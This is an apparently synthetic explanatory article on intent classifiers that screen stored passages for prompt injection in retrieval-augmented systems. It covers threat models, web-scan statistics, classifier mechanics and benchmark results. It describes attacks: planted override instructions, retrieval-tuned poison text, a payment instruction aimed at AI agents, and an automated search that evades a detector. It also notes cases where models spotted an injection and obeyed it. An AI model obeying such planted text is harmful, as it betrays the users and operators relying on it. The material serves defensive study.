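# Intent classifiers as a defence against stored prompt injection in retrieval-augmented systems

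## Stored prompt injection and the places where text can be screened

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant stored text and adds it to a language model's prompt before the model answers. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) traces the design to work by Lewis and colleagues in 2020. RAG is useful because a model's own knowledge ends with its training, and adding a document to a store is far easier than retraining the model. The stored text may come from a company wiki, a mailbox, a crawl of the web or earlier conversations with users. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can get text into the model's prompt.

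Stored prompt injection exploits that opening. An attacker plants instructions in the store, and the model may follow them when someone's later question retrieves them. One defence is an intent classifier, a separate model that labels a text as harmless or as an attempt to redirect the language model that will read it. The classifier can catch only attacks in the texts that reach it, so its coverage depends first on the route a document takes through the system.

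### From document to answer

Suppose an employee writes a page about travel expenses on a company wiki. An indexing program copies the page and cuts it into passages, pieces of a fixed size that the system will later fetch whole. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program saves each passage with its vector in a database.

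Months later a colleague asks how to claim the cost of a train ticket. The embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the system compares q with the vector d of every stored passage, usually by cosine similarity, q·d / (|q||d|), which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the vectors point the same way. The system takes the k best-scoring passages (often five) and combines them with the developer's standing instructions and the question to form a prompt. The model processes the whole prompt and writes an answer. The colleague typically never sees the prompt.

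That prompt is the weak point because it combines the developer's instructions, the question and the passages into one run of text. A developer can put a label such as "citations" above the passages, but the label is only more text. Database programmers solved a similar problem by passing a user's input through a separate channel, as a value that the database never executes. Prompts have no equally strict separation. Developers can train a model to give less weight to text under certain markers, but the model may still follow instructions placed there. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to this mixing of instructions and third-party data without a reliable boundary. *TRIS* (2026) observes that RAG systems treat retrieved evidence as trustworthy by default.

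In August 2023, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* illustrated the problem with an imaginary application that answers questions about people's taste in books. The store holds a line for each person, and the line for Sonia Young records that she liked Sherlock Holmes. When a user asks what she enjoys, the search fetches her line and the application answers correctly. An attacker then adds an entry that claims to overrule every other entry and names *The Divine Comedy* as everyone's favourite. The attacker needs only the form where users enter their preferences. Because the new entry concerns reading tastes in general, the search can fetch it alongside the genuine line for any person, and the application answers with the attacker's book. One planted entry can therefore change the answers that every user gets, although this is an illustration rather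 than an experiment and NVIDIA gives no success rate.

### Direct, indirect and stored injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the offending instructions. NVIDIA points out that in a simple application this mostly harms the user who typed them, because other people's prompts are unchanged. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) drew attention to indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Here someone other than the user supplies the instructions, which reach the model through content it reads, such as a web page or an email. Stored prompt injection is indirect injection in which the instructions sit in a document store, database or memory until the system retrieves them. For example, an injection is indirect if an assistant reads it on a hostile web page that a user asked it to open, and it is also stored if a crawler has copied that page into the assistant's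 knowledge base.

A stored injection can take effect months after it was planted, so the person who planted it may have left the company or closed their account before anybody notices a strange answer. A single entry can reach many users. Because the author of the entry is not the user, checking the user's identity, history or message gives no clue to the attack.

A store can be vulnerable without being open to the public. NVIDIA's *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) lists broad write access to RAG stores among the serious weaknesses that the company's testers commonly find. It gives the example of a system that searches a user's email. Anyone who can email that user can write to the store, and can target the text so narrowly that detection becomes extremely difficult. Closing the mailbox to outsiders would remove this risk, but it would also make the application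 much less useful.

### A planted passage must first be retrieved

A planted passage has no effect until the system retrieves it. The system retrieves only the k passages closest to the user's question, so a planted passage is left out if k or more harmless passages are closer. Many laboratory demonstrations avoided this requirement by putting the malicious text directly in the prompt or by building a store that contained little else.

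Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured the retrieval step separately. They took 100 questions from each of 11 standard test collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each question, they planted one malicious text and checked whether it ranked among the top five results. Text with no special preparation never did. Text tuned to score well against the target question reached the top five almost every time in most collections. In two collections the rates were lower, and typically passed 80% only after further tuning.

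The attack's success depended on how well the harmless documents already answered the question. The size of the store made no visible difference. On one of the more resistant collections, the fifth-best harmless document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A store with many good passages about expenses is therefore harder to poison on that subject than on one it barely covers.

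Both headline results need a qualification. The unprepared text was a generic command unrelated to the questions, so "never" probably understates the risk from an attacker who writes on topic, like the one in NVIDIA's bookshelf example. The near-perfect rate assumes an attacker who knows the question in advance and can test text against the system's embedding model. Text tuned on one embedding model often did badly on another; in one pairing only 10% of it got through. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs some knowledge of the target's embedding model, or a good guess. Both conditions are plausible inside a company, where staff can predict what their colleagues will ask.

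Search discards most clumsy attempts before anything else happens. This affects classifiers because the malicious passages that reach the prompt will tend to resemble a good answer to the question.

### Planted instructions on the live web

Two large scans in 2026 looked for planted instructions outside the laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases and checked the matches in a partly manual review. Including finds from Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

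Only the Common Crawl part supports an estimate of how common the practice is, at 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly one in 124,000. The true figure is higher by an unknown amount, because a search for set phrases misses anything worded differently and the archive leaves out much of what is behind a login. Reviewers confirmed only about half of the search's 31,206 matches. The rest included tutorials, documentation and other text that merely mentioned the phrases.

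About 70% of the instances are in places that a browser never displays. Khodayari and colleagues describe this share as non-rendered HTML, the markup language of web pages, but most of it is outside the page, in the HTTP headers that a server sends first. These technical lines contain 7,887 instances, over half of the total. Another 2,892 are in comments, metadata and structured data meant for search engines. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. Of those, the researchers found 2,703 concealed by methods such as tiny type or matching colours, and only 236 in plain view. Most of the others had gone by the time of the check. For a RAG system, this breakdown matters more than the total. A program that indexes only the text of a page will never store the headers, but it can store text in the same colour as its background, because programs that extract text commonly ignore colour.

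Most of these instructions are not attacks on a knowledge base. Site owners placed 78% of them, often to keep scrapers from reusing personal data or to unmask automated visitors. Visitors' comments and posts account for 1.4%, and only 13 instances were attempts to steal data. However, the injected text often persists. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

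To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the affected pages, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text. The researchers attribute the difference between formats to clues in the markup that the text was concealed, and say that stripping the markup makes a hidden command look like ordinary prose. Part of the difference may be spurious, since a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Still, developers of a RAG system that reduces pages to plain text before splitting them into passages should expect the higher rate.

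Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had the company's Gemini model classify the intent of each suspicious text, and reviewed the results by hand. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Most of what it found was pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, and it saw little sign of attackers using the more advanced methods from the research literature. Forcepoint, a security company, reported on its own search the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page it found contained a complete PayPal transaction with instructions for any AI agent able to make payments.

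A large web crawl will therefore routinely pick up planted instructions, though most of them so far are crude. Neither scan covers mailboxes, internal wikis or customer databases, where an attacker has a particular victim in mind and more reason to put effort into the attack.

### Where a classifier can stand

The most familiar kind of filter screens the user's message. A classifier there can catch direct injection, but stored text never passes through it. In NVIDIA's example, the user asks the harmless question of what books Sonia Young enjoys, and no filter on that message could block the attack without also blocking ordinary questions.

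A classifier can also screen each passage when the system stores it, or when the system retrieves it, before adding it to the prompt. Screening at storage requires only one check per passage. Screening at retrieval requires a check every time a passage is used, but the classifier can then use the user's question as context.

Memory is another place to screen text, and it is easy to overlook. Some assistants save notes from a conversation for later use. If the assistant reads a planted passage during the conversation, its note can carry the instruction into memory, where it looks like something the assistant itself recorded. NVIDIA's 2023 post already covered stored text from past interactions. A system that screens documents but not its own notes remains exposed to this kind of injection.

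A pipeline can contain several checks and still have no screen against stored injection. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes a system that redacts personal data from documents and scans them again for sensitive information before splitting them into passages and indexing them. It checks the user's prompt in a separate step. The document scans are meant to protect privacy, so they can miss a planted instruction that contains no personal data.

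NVIDIA's advice on how much to expect from screening at any of these points has shifted. The 2023 post held that developers can prevent stored injection by following the "age-old advice" to clean the input, limit its length and force it into a fixed format. This is sound advice for a field that should hold a book title, but it offers much less for a mailbox, where all the content is free prose. By September 2025, NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* had adopted "Assume prompt injection" as its guiding principle. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise denies that prompt injection is a technical problem one can solve and move on from.

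### What "intent" means, and how to measure a classifier

"Intent" can mean whether somebody wrote the text to redirect a model. It can also mean how well the text fits the user's request, so that a passage is suspect when it contains instructions the request gave no reason to expect. Or it can mean how likely the model is to follow the text once it is in the prompt.

The planted entry in NVIDIA's example is on topic for a question about books, so it could well pass the check that NVIDIA's red team later recommended, which tests whether retrieved documents are on-topic for the query, even though any reader could see the entry's purpose. Recognising an injection's purpose also does not ensure that a model will ignore it. Khodayari and colleagues saw six cases in which a model pointed out the injection and then complied with it. A detector that looked at how the model responds to retrieved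 text would not have to rely on the text's wording. *When Context Bites* (2026) comes close to this with D-SCAN, which monitors the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output. In a poisoned prompt, those weights concentrate on the planted documents. This signal reflects a document's influence on the answer, which is not quite the same as obedience to an instruction, and it can also arise from knowledge poisoning, where the planted text makes false statements but gives no orders.

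A classifier usually returns a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which the system flags a passage. The detection rate is the share of malicious passages it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless passages it flags. If a system retrieves 10,000 passages, of which 10 are malicious, and the classifier flags 9 of those 10 along with 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is about 1%, but 100 of its 109 alarms are false. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but could miss more attacks. When malicious text is as rare as one page in 124,000, most alarms are false even at a very low false-alarm rate.

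The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the language model does what the attacker wanted. Chang and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the model gives the attacker's answer when the planted text is in the store and does not give it when the text is absent. By that definition, their tuned text succeeded nearly every time with most of the 11 open models they tried, whereas Khodayari and colleagues recorded a success rate of at most 8%. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Chang and colleagues wrote one forceful text and tested it on short questions, while Khodayari and colleagues used whatever site owners had written and asked for summaries. A passage can get past a classifier and still fail because the model ignores it, so a low attack success rate may be due to the model and be little evidence of how well the classifier in front of it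 works.

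## How a classifier scores a stored passage

An intent classifier assigns a passage a single score, and the operator's rules turn that score into a decision. Each step affects which attacks the system catches, and the system can miss an attack before the classifier processes any of its text.

### From text to score

Before the classifier scores a passage, a program extracts the words from the web page or file, removes the markup and standardises spacing and characters. This reduces false alarms, because a classifier trained on sentences tends to give page code high scores. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on harmless text and on planted instructions from public test collections. Removing the markup from harmless README files, which introduce software projects, cut the share that the classifier PIGuard flagged from 24.6% to 5.6%. However, markup can also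 show that somebody hid text from human readers. A pipeline can keep both benefits by recording which text is invisible and then discarding the tags. It should also give the language model the same cleaned copy as the classifier, because otherwise the classifier checks a different text from the one the model receives.

A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. By inserting spaces, an attacker can break a familiar word into fragments that were rare in the classifier's training data. Meta reports in *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the documentation for its second-generation Prompt Guard classifiers, that it changed the tokenizer to resist such tricks.

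Many small classifiers can read at most 512 tokens at a time, which is somewhat under 400 English words. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* cuts the text off at that length, so an instruction that begins at token 600 never reaches the classifier. With *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a version of Meta's classifier that an independent developer retrained for RAG, users must cut from the beginning when an attack may sit at the end of a document, but the classifier then misses any attack in the part removed. Meta recommends splitting long text into windows and scanning them in parallel, but a boundary can then fall in the middle of an instruction. Overlapping the windows solves most of this problem. Sheltron, one of the classifiers that Liu tested, moves a 1,024-token window forward 768 tokens at a time, so any instruction of up to 256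 tokens fits entirely within at least one window.

For each window, the classifier produces two numbers known as logits, z₀ for harmless and z₁ for injection. The softmax function converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁))

Suppose the logits are 1.2 for harmless and 2.0 for injection. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32, e^2.0 is about 7.39, and the score is 7.39 / (3.32 + 7.39) = 0.69. The classifier flags this passage at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The score depends only on the gap between the logits, which here is 0.8. A score of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.2. The RAG version of Prompt Guard 2 has a threshold of 0.9808, which its developer chose to keep false alarms to 2% or less on development data. Reaching that threshold requires a gap of about 3.9.

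Scores partly reflect the mixture of examples in training, so a score of 0.69 does not mean the passage has a 69% chance of being malicious. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained the classifier now known as PIGuard on 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 injections, so about one example in five was an attack. In a store where one passage in 100,000 is an attack, a passage with the same score is far less likely to be malicious.

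If a text fills several windows, the system must combine their scores, usually by taking the highest. An average would hide a short attack in a long document. If one window scores 0.95 and nine others score 0.02, the average is only 0.11. But taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely for long documents. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of n windows with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at 1% and 20 windows, that is 18%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same documents, which lowers the figure, but an operator who scans whole documents still needs a higher threshold than one who scans short passages.

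Finally, the system can drop the passage, pass it, or quarantine it, which means keeping it out of prompts until somebody has reviewed it. An operator with two thresholds can use all three options, for example by dropping everything above 0.9 and quarantining everything between 0.5 and 0.9. With these thresholds, the passage in the worked example would wait for a reviewer.

### What the training examples teach

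Developers of small classifiers usually fine-tune an existing text model, which means they continue its training on labelled examples. Most use DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that processes a whole text at once and doesn't generate text. For each example, the training program computes a loss, typically −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. In the worked example, the loss is 0.37 if the passage really was an injection and 1.17 if it was harmless. Training can reduce the loss using any feature that separates the malicious examples from the harmless ones, even if that feature doesn't reflect what the writer wanted.

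Many of the malicious training examples come from people attacking chatbots. The datasets listed for *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, the first version of Protect AI's classifier, include entries from Gandalf and HackAPrompt, two games in which players try to trick a language model. They also include jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and several collections of ordinary chat instructions. Nearly all of this is text that a user might type, whereas a stored passage is more likely to be a page from a manual. When Li and Liu assembled 20 public datasets for PIGuard, they noticed that few of the attacks were inside formats such as spreadsheets, so they had the language model GPT-4o-mini write 435 more examples in 17 formats, including emails, tables and log files.

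Attackers and researchers also reuse the same wording. So many collected attacks tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions that a classifier can achieve a low loss by treating the word "ignore" as proof of an attack. In *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul classified prompts by vocabulary alone. They described each prompt by how often it used each term, ignoring word order and giving more weight to rarer terms. They then compressed these counts into a few numbers and fitted a linear classifier, which reached a precision and recall of about 0.96. They acknowledge that this success may reflect a lack of diversity in the attack collection.

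To measure the harm from such shortcuts, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three words typical of attacks. They found the words by comparing each word's frequency rank in attacks with its rank in harmless prompts, then had GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers prune the list. The second version of Protect AI's classifier passed only 57% of the sentences, and Meta's first Prompt Guard passed fewer than 1%. Protect AI's classifier flagged a harmless question about whether the writer could ignore a warning in some code, and the classifier's attention was concentrated on the word "ignore".

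Li and Liu also propose a remedy. They run every token in the vocabulary through the trained classifier on its own. No single token can be an attack, so each one that the classifier flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens, and the developers add these to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch. The pass rate on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, while detection of real attacks went from 76% to 77%. A standard method of discouraging shortcuts achieved almost the same pass rate but reduced detection to 66%. The 87% is probably inflated, since Li and Liu generated the added sentences and the test sentences with the same model and prompt.

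Some current models still have the bias. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. The paper's new model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) concludes more broadly that current defences often respond to "attack-like surface patterns rather than the underlying intent". Because of this bias, a stored security manual that discusses injection will set off false alarms, and a planted passage that contains none of the stock phrases may score as low as any other page.

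The text around an attack matters as much as its wording. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, a public collection of planted instructions, and found 53 of them, all as short prompts. Liu then placed all 62 in product names in a simulated shop database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the database records that carried an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that carried an unfamiliar one. Training on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it inside a different kind of text. This explains much of the gap between a classifier's results on familiar and unfamiliar data. According to Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the first Prompt Guard detected 99.5% of injections from the same sources as its training data, but only 71.4% of indirect injections from an unfamiliar collection. Meta recommends that developers train classifiers on text from the application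 itself. *CAPTURE* (2025) does this with separate classifiers for Python, films and stocks, each trained on malicious and harmless sentences from its own subject.

A classifier's labels determine what it counts as an attack. Meta's first Prompt Guard had three: benign, jailbreak and injection. "Jailbreak" covered explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, and "injection" covered any out-of-place command, such as a request on a web page that the assistant recommend one product above all others. Meta advised developers to filter users' messages for jailbreaks only, but third-party text for both, because commands are expected from users but not in documents. Meta dropped the injection label from Prompt Guard 2 because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". The new classifiers flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so the product request falls outside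 their definition of an attack. Developers who upgrade will get fewer false alarms but lose the label Meta intended for documents.

Meta also changed the loss function in Prompt Guard 2. The softmax score depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 11.2 and 12.0 would give the same 0.69 as before. Energy, whose basic form is −ln(e^(z₀) + e^(z₁)), also depends on the size of the logits and becomes strongly negative when they are large. Meta's training penalises strongly negative energy on harmless examples, which discourages the classifier from fitting those examples too closely. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, detection rose from 21.2% in the first version to 97.5% in the second. However, the test consisted of direct jailbreaks, so it gives little evidence of performance on stored passages.

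### Classifiers, judges and activation detectors

A small fine-tuned classifier normally reads only the passage. Some recent ones also accept a label for the source of the text. When Liu labelled harmless text as software tool output rather than "other", Sheltron's false-alarm rate on one set fell from 28.6% to 10.6%.

A developer can instead ask a general-purpose language model to act as a judge, which requires a question but no training data. Liu asked two such models to answer yes or no and used the probabilities of the first word to compute a score, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). An operator can compare this with a threshold like any other score. PromptArmor, another judge, also copies out the suspected injection so that the system can remove it and keep the rest. A judge's results depend heavily on the question. Liu's question was whether the text tried to make the assistant do something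 the user had not requested. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, one judge caught over 60% of planted instructions in code, but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu's judges also read the user's request, which makes them task-aware classifiers.

Activation detectors use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. AttentionTracker measures how far the model's attention moves from the original instruction to the injected one, and TaskTracker compares the model's internal state before and after it processes outside text. Because both look for a departure from the original task, they can miss a planted instruction that stays close to it, such as one that asks for a wrong answer to the user's question.

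Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, timed detectors of all three kinds:

| Detector | What it reads | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | The passage | 0.012 |
| Protect AI, version 2 | The passage | 0.012 |
| PIGuard | The passage | 0.013 |
| PIShield | Activations of an 8-billion-parameter model on the passage | 0.033 |
| AttentionTracker | Attention of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the instruction and passage | 0.038 |
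| TaskTracker | Change in an 8-billion-parameter model's activations | 0.519 |
| PromptArmor | The passage, through a question to GPT-4o-mini | 1.044 |

These times vary with hardware and text length. Meta reports 0.092 seconds for the first Prompt Guard on a full 512-token window, about eight times as long. The ranking is more useful than the exact values. A judge can take nearly a hundred times as long as a small classifier.

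### PIShield

PIShield relies on the fact that a planted instruction is still an instruction, whatever it asks for. Developers train chat models to recognise and follow instructions, so a model's internal state should differ depending on whether a text contains one.

As a language model processes text, it keeps a vector for each token and updates it at every layer. This running vector is known as the residual stream, and the one for the last token draws on everything before it. PIShield gives the passage alone to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, as if a user had sent it. It takes the last token's vector h from layer 14 and computes the score

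s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training determines the weights w and the constant b. This is the softmax formula again, with w·h + b in place of the gap between the logits. The language model needs no retraining and writes no answer, so each text requires a single pass. It can also read thousands of words at once, which removes most of the need for windows. To choose the layer, Zou and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data and kept the layer whose classifier was most accurate on it.

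The training data consists of 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated texts. Half of the clean texts are short inputs from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks for language models, and half are Wikipedia extracts of 100 to 10,000 words. Of the contaminated texts, 5,000 are Wikipedia extracts with an Alpaca instruction inserted at a random point, 2,500 are short inputs with an instruction at the end, and 2,500 are instructions alone. Because the injected instructions are ordinary requests, such as summarising a text, the classifier cannot succeed by learning attackers' stock phrases.

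On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of harmless texts across six test collections and missed 1.4% of attacks across eight. Each of the eight other detectors had at least one of these error rates above 30%. PIShield's worst result was a 6% miss rate on attacks from unfamiliar subjects. The method also worked with two other instruction-tuned models, although with the larger Llama model it missed 15% of the attacks in one set of long stories. It failed with the version of Llama without instruction tuning, where no layer gave good results, which supports the researchers' explanation of why the method works.

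Several features of the tests favour PIShield. Four of the attack collections consist of one everyday task inserted into the data for another. Zou and colleagues made their training examples in a very similar way, and Liu's results suggest that such a match raises scores. Every text in the two collections of long attacks uses the same sentence pattern three times. Most of the harmless texts, such as encyclopedia paragraphs, stories and answer options, contain few instructions.

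Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may raise false alarms when harmless instructions legitimately appear in the data. This limitation matters most for a RAG system because a source like a company wiki consists largely of instructions to fill in a form, attach a receipt or send it to the finance office. PIShield detects whether a text contains an instruction, not whether somebody planted it to redirect a model. An operator would need to measure the false-alarm rate on the wiki itself before relying on the 0.5% figure.

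The researchers also tested PIShield against an attacker who had full access to the detector and to the language model behind it. An automated search rewrote each planted instruction over 100 rounds to lower PIShield's score while keeping the model producing the attacker's answer. PIShield still missed only 2% of attacks in one collection and none in three others, with 100 examples in each. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict, because whatever makes a text effective as an instruction also makes it detectable. This is plausible, but the test is too narrow to establish it, since they tried one search method, with one balance between the two aims, on short texts. They also do not report how often the rewritten instructions still worked on the model.

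### Detectors of malicious queries

Research on "malicious intent detection" often addresses a problem other than screening stored passages. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes ADRAG, a 149-million-parameter classifier from Apple for user queries. "Retrieval-augmented" here means that the classifier retrieves earlier queries with their labels, which help with ambiguous cases such as a request for songs similar to one with a violent title.

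ADRAG looks for harmful or prohibited requests, and a planted entry that makes an assistant name the wrong favourite book is neither. Such a detector may also flag a hospital's page on overdoses, although the page gives the model no instructions. Users' queries are mostly short requests, and a classifier that treats requests as normal would not flag one merely because it appears in the middle of a document. Retrieving labelled examples would add little, because those closest to a stored passage would be user queries on the same subject, labelled for harmfulness rather than for planted instructions.

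A developer could reuse ADRAG's design by filling its example store with labelled passages, but those passages would also need protection. ADRAG's store takes in user feedback, and Guo and colleagues warn that a single misleading example can destabilise the classifier's prediction.

### Screening at storage or at retrieval

A classifier that reads only the passage gives it the same score at storage and at retrieval. The system can therefore compute the score once, save it with the passage and look it up at retrieval. If the operator later changes the threshold, the saved scores remain valid.

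At the speeds Zou and colleagues measured, a small classifier would need about 3.3 hours to score a store of a million passages on one machine, and a judge would need about 12 days. If users ask 10,000 questions a day and each retrieves five passages, screening at retrieval requires 50,000 checks a day and reaches a million checks in 20 days. Screening at storage therefore requires fewer checks for a small store with heavy traffic, while screening at retrieval requires fewer for a huge archive that people seldom consult. Screening at retrieval also delays answers. Five checks in a row add 0.06 seconds with the small classifier and 5.2 seconds with the judge, although running them in parallel would reduce both delays. Nobody is waiting for an answer when a passage is stored, so there is time for a slower detector or a human reviewer.

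A task-aware classifier has to run at retrieval, because the user's question is not available earlier. Screening at retrieval also covers text that entered the store outside the normal ingestion process, such as an assistant's own notes or text written directly to the database.

Scoring at storage and scoring at retrieval also differ when an instruction runs across several passages. At storage, the system still has the whole document and can scan it before splitting it, using windows that span the planned boundaries. At retrieval, it may have only part of the instruction, which could look harmless. But an attacker can also divide an instruction between separate documents, so that the parts first appear together in the prompt. To detect this, the system has to score the retrieved passages together as well as individually.

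Classifiers improve, so a passage that passed in 2024 might fail today. Screening at retrieval applies a new classifier to old text automatically. Screening at storage does so only if the operator rescans the store, which takes one night for a million passages with a small classifier. The rescan can be worthwhile because planted text tends to stay in the store, and it lets the operator find an attack before anyone's question retrieves it and trace other entries from the same author. For this, the system has to keep the original documents and a record of who wrote them, because the passages alone no longer show the hidden markup or the neighbouring text they were split from.

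## Judging a passage against what the user asked

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rai, introduces a classifier called nokast-secureRAG. Rai gives the example of an order to delete all previous output, which is ordinary documentation in a disk utility's manual but an attack in a news article that an assistant retrieves during a conversation.

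A classifier that receives only the sentence gives it the same score in the manual and in the attack. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier wrongly flags the manual, and if it is below, the classifier lets the attack through. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other, and better training does not help because both copies still get the same score. On a test made entirely of such pairs, the classifier would label exactly one sentence in each pair correctly, for an accuracy of 50%.

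In practice a classifier receives a whole passage, and the surrounding text often shows whether its instructions are an attack, since a page full of numbered commands is probably a manual. But the passage can also be ambiguous. For example, a wiki page might tell the reader to email a list of open invoices to an outside accountant. This may be the correct answer if the user asked how to close the monthly accounts, but an assistant that can send email has no reason to act on it if the user asked when the canteen opens. A task-aware classifier scores the question and the passage together, so it can give the same passage different scores for different questions. Liu's judges did this with general-purpose models, whereas nokast-secureRAG is a small model trained for the purpose.

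### Training a small model on questions and passages

nokast-secureRAG has about 0.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on the user's own hardware. It takes a question and a passage, writes a short explanation of how they relate, and then outputs one of three labels: safe, suspicious or malicious instruction.

Writing thousands of labelled examples by hand is expensive, so Rai had larger models produce them. The teacher, a 35-billion-parameter model, wrote 5,233 records, each with a question, a passage and a label. It labelled 3,116 safe, 1,917 malicious and 200 suspicious. The malicious passages include plain injected commands, poisoned knowledge-base entries, attempts to redefine the assistant's role and attempts to extract personal data. The attack is always in the passage, not the question.

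The judge, a 120-billion-parameter model from a different family, then labelled every record again without access to the teacher's label. The two labels matched for 95% of the records, and Rai set the other 260 aside. Rai then fine-tuned a small model, the student, on 3,835 of the matching records using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Training took less than 15 minutes on a single machine.

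Rai compared the student with five other detectors, among them Llama Guard 3, Meta's general filter for harmful content:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Matched pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
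| The student before fine-tuning | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |

The detection and false-alarm rates come from 659 test records on which the teacher and judge agreed. The last column comes from 120 matched pairs. For each pair, the teacher placed the same sentence in a harmless passage and a malicious one. The student received the user's question along with the passage, both before and after fine-tuning, while the other detectors received only the passage.

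A high detection rate can be misleading. Prompt Guard caught 90% of the attacks, but it also flagged most of the harmless passages that contained instructions, so it almost never classified both records in a pair correctly. nokast-secureRAG classified both correctly in 90 pairs, and its accuracy on individual records implies that it classified exactly one correctly in each of the other 30.

### How much the question contributes

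The matched pairs do not isolate the effect of giving a classifier the user's question. The two halves of a pair share one sentence and differ in the rest of the passage. Protect AI's classifier never received the question and still got 54% of the pairs right, while a classifier limited to the shared sentence would have got none. The rest of the passage must therefore be enough to classify many of the pairs correctly. Besides receiving the question, nokast-secureRAG also had the advantage of having trained on other text by the same teacher. Running it on the pairs with the questions removed would separate the two effects, but Rai reports that experiment only for the 659 ordinary test records.

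The labels of the pairs are also open to doubt, because the judge disputed at least one label in roughly half of the pairs. Rai used the teacher's labels anyway, arguing that the way the teacher built the pairs makes the labels reliable. The student agreed with these labels more often than a model with 240 times as many parameters did, but this may be partly because it had learned the teacher's habits.

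Removing the question made little difference on the ordinary test records. The detection rate fell from 99.4% to 98.7% (two more missed attacks among 311), and the false-alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8% (four more false alarms among 342 harmless passages). Most of the synthetic attacks are recognisable from the passage alone, so the question can help only in the few ambiguous cases.

The classifier did worse with the wrong question than with no question. When Rai paired each passage with the question from another record, the detection rate stayed at 99.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 8.5%. In a RAG system, search often returns passages that have little to do with the question, especially when the store covers the subject poorly. A task-aware classifier may flag some of these merely for being irrelevant.

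The main results apply to attacks like those in the training data, because the same teacher model wrote the training and test records. Rai found no near-duplicates between the two sets, but the teacher reused attack templates in both. Rai did not test the classifier against an adaptive attacker, or on financial, medical or legal documents, where harmless instructions are common. The classifier also missed nearly all planted passages that stated falsehoods without giving instructions.

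The checks are also slow, with a single one taking a median of 404 milliseconds, or 293 with faster serving software, against Rai's target of less than 100. Most of that time goes into writing the explanation, which averages about 36 words. Checking five passages one after another would add 1.5 to 2 seconds to an answer. Processing many checks in a batch reduces the average to 37 milliseconds each, but a system cannot prepare the batch in advance because each check depends on the user's question.

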